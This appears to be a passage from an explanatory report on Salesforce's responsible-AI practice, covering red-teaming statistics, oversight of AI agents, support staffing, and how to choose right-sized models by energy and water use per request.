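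Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) counts 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises by September 2024. In one case, work with a partner cut biased outputs from 69% to 4%. This is good evidence that testing can find a serious fault and that engineers can then reduce it. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how often customers saw bias. Salesforce also cautions that a toxicity score can't show how severe the toxic content is, and that a model may score well on a public test because it trained on the questions.

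A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a company would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of seeing no failures in 300 trials. After 300 trials without a failure, it can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For the company with 10,000 drafts a week, that could still mean up to 100 bad drafts a week. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

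The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 300 rewordings of one question about routers gives much less assurance than testing 300 different questions. A company that changes its model or its documents has to start the trials over.

### When agents act between reviews

An AI agent may look up an order, issue a refund, update the customer's record and send an email before anyone sees the result. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of twenty-action tasks will contain at least one error. Later actions may also build on an earlier mistake. Even a test of 300 actions with no errors would barely rule out a 1% error rate per action.

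In Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, the average number of agent actions per customer account grew by 31% a month for 15 months, which compounds to roughly 57 times the starting figure. No company can hire reviewers at that rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI research, the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand.

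Salesforce's principles for agents keep the five headings from 2023 but change their content. Accuracy now includes sorting each request into a topic with its own instructions and permitted actions, so that an agent for delivery questions is not allowed to discuss a contract. Empowerment now requires "meaningful and effective hand-offs" between agents and people, with people in control of high-risk decisions. Goldman expects work to pass between agents and people many times, and says companies must be able to see whether a person or an AI made each decision.

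Salesforce's sales-email agent hands a question to a person when it cannot answer confidently or when the subject falls outside its topics. These triggers will miss the errors that matter most, which are confident mistakes on permitted topics. Fixed limits are safer for serious actions. For example, an agent could be required to get approval for any refund above $200, however confident it is.

The sales agent also shows how hard it is to supervise the rest. It sends emails in batches after a delay to give managers time to read them. But in its 2025 impact report, Salesforce admitted that the product "faces challenges in providing dynamic and scalable oversight", because it stored each message in a separate customer record and managers could not easily see them all together. Dashboards were still in development. By August 2025, Goldman was describing a "command center" that summarizes the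 work of hundreds of agents and picks out anomalies. Salesforce also notes in the impact report that the trust layer does not mask personal information for agents, so a company that moves from drafts to agents loses that safeguard.

Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* describes the company's review process for the year to January 2026. Product teams answer questions about risk, software sorts the answers, and specialists look more closely at the higher-risk cases and test some of them. Before launch, teams are expected to sign a statement that they have met the company's standards. Salesforce put more than 370 internal uses and 240 customer-facing features through this process.

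The process applies selective review to products instead of drafts, and it makes sense for the same reasons. The totals count reviews, so they do not measure how many failures the process prevented. Teams "may retest" after an update, which is too weak for agents, since a small change to an agent's instructions or tools can alter everything it does afterwards.

### Support staff

The guidelines present AI as a way to support workers, and the principles for agents include a promise to "supercharge human capabilities". One of Goldman's examples is 1-800Accountant, a tax and accounting firm that gives routine questions to AI and leaves the rest to its experts. She also described a British town council that offered social workers a tool to write up their visits so that they could go straight home. They refused it because they wanted to go back to the office and talk to colleagues instead of burdening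 their spouses.

Salesforce's own support department is a harder test of the promise. In its account of how AI is changing work, Salesforce says technical support engineers have moved into other jobs, including customer success, contract renewals and "forward deployed" engineering. That is much better for those engineers than dismissal, but unless the company replaced them, it now has fewer support jobs. A fair assessment of whether AI supports workers would have to count the lost jobs as well as the people who found new ones.

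The moves also affect review, because engineers who have spent years solving customers' problems are the most likely to notice a wrong answer, and their successors would have learned by handling routine questions. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results do not cover long-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills. A company that hands its routine support to AI should keep enough experienced staff to check the work and give newer staff enough cases of their own to become good reviewers.

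## Choosing a model with energy use in mind

Every draft a model writes and every action an agent takes uses electricity, and most of the IT leaders in Salesforce's survey expected generative AI to increase their carbon footprint. The remedy in the fifth guideline is to use "right-sized" models. Goldman and Baxter, who were addressing developers, thought a small model could beat a larger one that was "more sparsely trained", which presumably means trained on too little text for its size. Most companies buy their models, so for them right-sizing means choosing the smallest model that does the task well enough.

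### Finding the right size

A buyer can do this in four steps:

1. Decide how accurate the answers must be before looking at any model. A company that sorts customer messages might require 90% recall for urgent ones.
2. Collect a few hundred real requests and run them through models of several sizes.
3. Choose the smallest model that meets the standard.
4. Measure the energy that each finished task takes in real use, or the nearest available substitute, and test again when the supplier changes the model.

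The order in which a company tests models matters, because if it starts with the largest and likes the results, it has little reason to try a smaller one. Salesforce offers a benchmark that scores models for use in customer-management software on accuracy, cost, speed, trust and safety, and sustainability. This could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the buyer's own requests are a better test of the models.

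### Training and use

A model takes energy first when its developer trains it and then whenever it answers a request:

total energy = training energy + (energy per request × number of requests)

Suppose training takes 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and each request takes 1 watt-hour. Since 1,000 MWh is a billion watt-hours, one billion requests would use as much energy as training. A popular chatbot with 100 million requests a day would reach that total in ten days. The company that drafts 10,000 emails a week would need about 1,900 years.

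A company that buys access to a model mainly controls the energy used to run it. The developer has already spent the training energy, but the buyer can choose a model that uses less energy per request and can send fewer requests. The buyer's payments help fund the next model, so it also has a little influence over training.

The first term also covers more than the final training run. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a July 2026 guide from the research institute Epoch AI, Ostrovsky explains that developers use far more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on that run. At three developers, including OpenAI, the final run made up less than a quarter of what they spent on computing for research and development.

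In 2023 Salesforce stated that training a large language model may take up to 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh), as much as "more than 1,000 U.S. households" use in a year. This upper figure is ten times the training energy in the example. The household comparison is nearly right. Epoch AI puts the average US household's use at 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, so 10 GWh would supply about 950 homes.

The 10 GWh figure is less certain. It matches an estimate for training a model like GPT-3 that Sajjad Moazeni, an engineer at the University of Washington, gave to UW News (2023) that July. GeekWire noted that other researchers had calculated much less. Moazeni also thought that ChatGPT might use around 1 GWh a day to answer queries, in which case it would have used more energy on answers than on training after ten days. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023, focusing on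 it drew buyers' attention to training, the part of the total they could do least about.

### Energy and water per request

Published energy figures for one request range from about a quarter of a watt-hour to 150 watt-hours, mostly because they count different things. In 2025 Google Cloud gave figures for a median prompt. Its energy figure covers the AI chips, the servers around them, idle machines and the data centre's overhead. Garland and Heneghan (2026) list similar numbers from OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft Research in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. The water figures for OpenAI and the French developer Mistral come from United Nations University's *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible*. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude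 Code, a programming agent.

| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Energy | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median text prompt in the Gemini apps | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL |
| Microsoft Research | Median query | 0.31 Wh | – |
| OpenAI | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | about 0.33 mL |
| Ostrovsky | 100-word message to a free chatbot, plus a share of development | 0.6 Wh | – |
| Hausfather | Average prompt to a programming agent | about 150 Wh | – |
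| Mistral | One page of text | – | 50 mL |

A single chat message uses very little. Even Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds.

A company can't find its total energy use by multiplying the median per prompt by its number of prompts. If nine requests take 0.2 Wh each and a tenth takes 10 Wh, the total is 11.8 Wh, almost six times the 2 Wh that the median would give. Garland and Heneghan modelled this for Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts gave a total 3.4 times too low for present use and about 15 times too low in a heavy-use scenario for 2030. Part of the gap came from extra requests that software sends on a user's behalf. Their central estimate of present use at a university of 20,000 students was still small, at 17.3 MWh a year,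 with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. Two average US households use more than that central estimate.

Water use is harder to compare, and the published figures are a poor basis for choosing between suppliers. Google multiplied its energy figure by the average water use of all its data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, so the five drops are estimated from an average. OpenAI has not disclosed how it calculated its figure. Mistral's figure is nearly 200 times Google's, but it is for a page of text while Google's is for a prompt, and the two companies may not count the same water.

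### Energy ratings

Buyers can compare models' energy use more fairly if the models were all tested on the same hardware with the same inputs. The AI Energy Score, which Salesforce launched in February 2025 with Carnegie Mellon University and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Cohere, tests models this way. It began with 166 models and ten tasks, such as writing text and captioning images. Models receive from one star for the highest energy use to five for the lowest. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) compares these ratings to the energy labels on household appliances.

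AI Energy Score's watt-hour figures are more useful than its star ratings. It awards stars for text generation within each of three size classes, so a large model can earn five stars while using more energy than a small model with one star. On the leaderboard, QwQ-32B-Preview has five stars and used 54.6 Wh for 1,000 requests, while Phi-4 has one star and used 28.7 Wh.

The scheme doesn't rate accuracy, so a buyer should consult it only for models that have already passed the company's own test. It also counts only the energy used by graphics chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) attributes 50–70% of a data centre's energy use to AI chips, which suggests that the real total is 1.4 to 2 times the scheme's figure.

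On the same leaderboard, the smallest model doesn't always use the least energy. SmolLM3-3B used 18 Wh for 1,000 ordinary text requests, but 12,791 Wh on what appears to be the reasoning test, in which models write out long workings before they answer. The larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 9,462 Wh on that test. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average across the models in an AI Energy Score study. For a simple task, turning reasoning off may save far more energy than switching to a smaller model.

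Salesforce helped create the scheme, but there is no sign that this raised its ratings. Two of its image-captioning models have five stars, while its SFR-Embedding-Mistral model has one star and used more energy than any other model on its task.

### Retries, corrections and long answers

A small model may need several attempts at a task and still use less energy than a large one. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates that suppliers' most capable models use nearly four times as much energy on average as their light ones. Suppose a small model uses 0.25 Wh per draft and a large one uses 1 Wh. If software can detect the small model's failures and pass those tasks to the large model, the average energy per task is 0.25 Wh plus 1 Wh times the small model's failure rate. This saves energy as long as the small model fails less than 75% of the time.

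Failures that software can't recognize are a bigger problem. For 10,000 emails a week, the small model saves 7.5 kWh, worth $1.50 at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. If its error rate is one percentage point higher, it also produces 100 more bad drafts. Correcting them all at a minute each would take someone an hour and forty minutes. If reviewers catch only 70% of them, 30 more errors reach customers. The small model still uses less energy, even counting the reviewer's laptop, but the savings don't justify the extra work and errors. The company should set its accuracy standard first and not lower it to save electricity.

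Comparing energy per token (a word or piece of a word) can also mislead a buyer, because it can make long answers look efficient. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that each request uses a fixed amount of energy to read the prompt, plus more for every token of the answer. If the fixed amount is 0.1 Wh and each token adds 0.001 Wh, an answer of 100 tokens takes 0.2 Wh and one of 900 tokens takes 1 Wh. The long answer uses about half as much energy per token but five times as much in total. Energy per accepted answer is the better measure, because it includes the energy used by both wordiness and retries.

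### Agents and growing use

Agents increase the number of requests and usually make each one longer. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work. He estimated the total at 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. Using the published figures for chat prompts, the estimate would have been about 0.3 kWh.

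He is an unusually heavy user. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session takes 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times. The ratio for tokens can be much higher. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents used 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task. Energy use doesn't rise in proportion to tokens, partly because re-reading stored text takes less energy than processing new text. Even at 27 times, a company that moved from a top model to a light one and then replaced its chatbot with an agent would use nearly seven times as much energy per session as before.

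Using less energy per request can also encourage more requests, an effect known as rebound. If total energy use rises as a result, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Google reported in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months. A cut of that size reduces the total energy used to answer requests only if the number of requests grows less than 33-fold. Ostrovsky concludes that, across the industry, larger models and greater demand have outweighed the gains in efficiency.

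Not all of that growth is rebound. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and many of the new users probably came because the models got better, not because each answer took less electricity. Either way, a company can respond by tracking its total energy use as well as the energy per request, and by asking which tasks need a model at all, since some, such as confirming a delivery, can be done with an ordinary template.

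### What suppliers do not disclose

The last step of the procedure, measuring energy in use, is the hardest for a buyer of closed models, because these run only on computers their suppliers choose. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Google's median is for an app, so it can't help a buyer choose between two Gemini models. Anthropic has published no energy figure per prompt or per token, according to Hausfather.

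The Sustainable AI Group estimates the energy use of closed models by measuring open models on known hardware and matching each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. It found that energy use for the same task can differ more than 30-fold between models. Price is only a rough guide, because the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one comparison in five. The group's *CLEER Dashboard* assigns every model the same number of tokens, so a buyer still has to allow for models that write more. Response time is another rough guide. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) found that it tracks energy use, although a slow answer may also be due to a busy server.

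Suppliers often don't reveal where they run a request either, and for a guideline about carbon, the location may matter more than the size of the model. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) compared a typical request to one open model on identical hardware and found that it emitted 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 3.2 grams in Texas. The comparison favors Berget AI, which is a Swedish supplier, but the company also shows customers the estimated emissions of each request, which larger suppliers could do too.

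Until they do, a buyer can ask for the information in the contract. The AI Energy Score offers standard wording that requires a supplier to provide a rating or detailed energy figures, and lets the buyer treat failure to do so as a breach. A small customer may not get OpenAI or Google to sign it, but a large one has a better chance and should also ask which region's electricity will power its requests.
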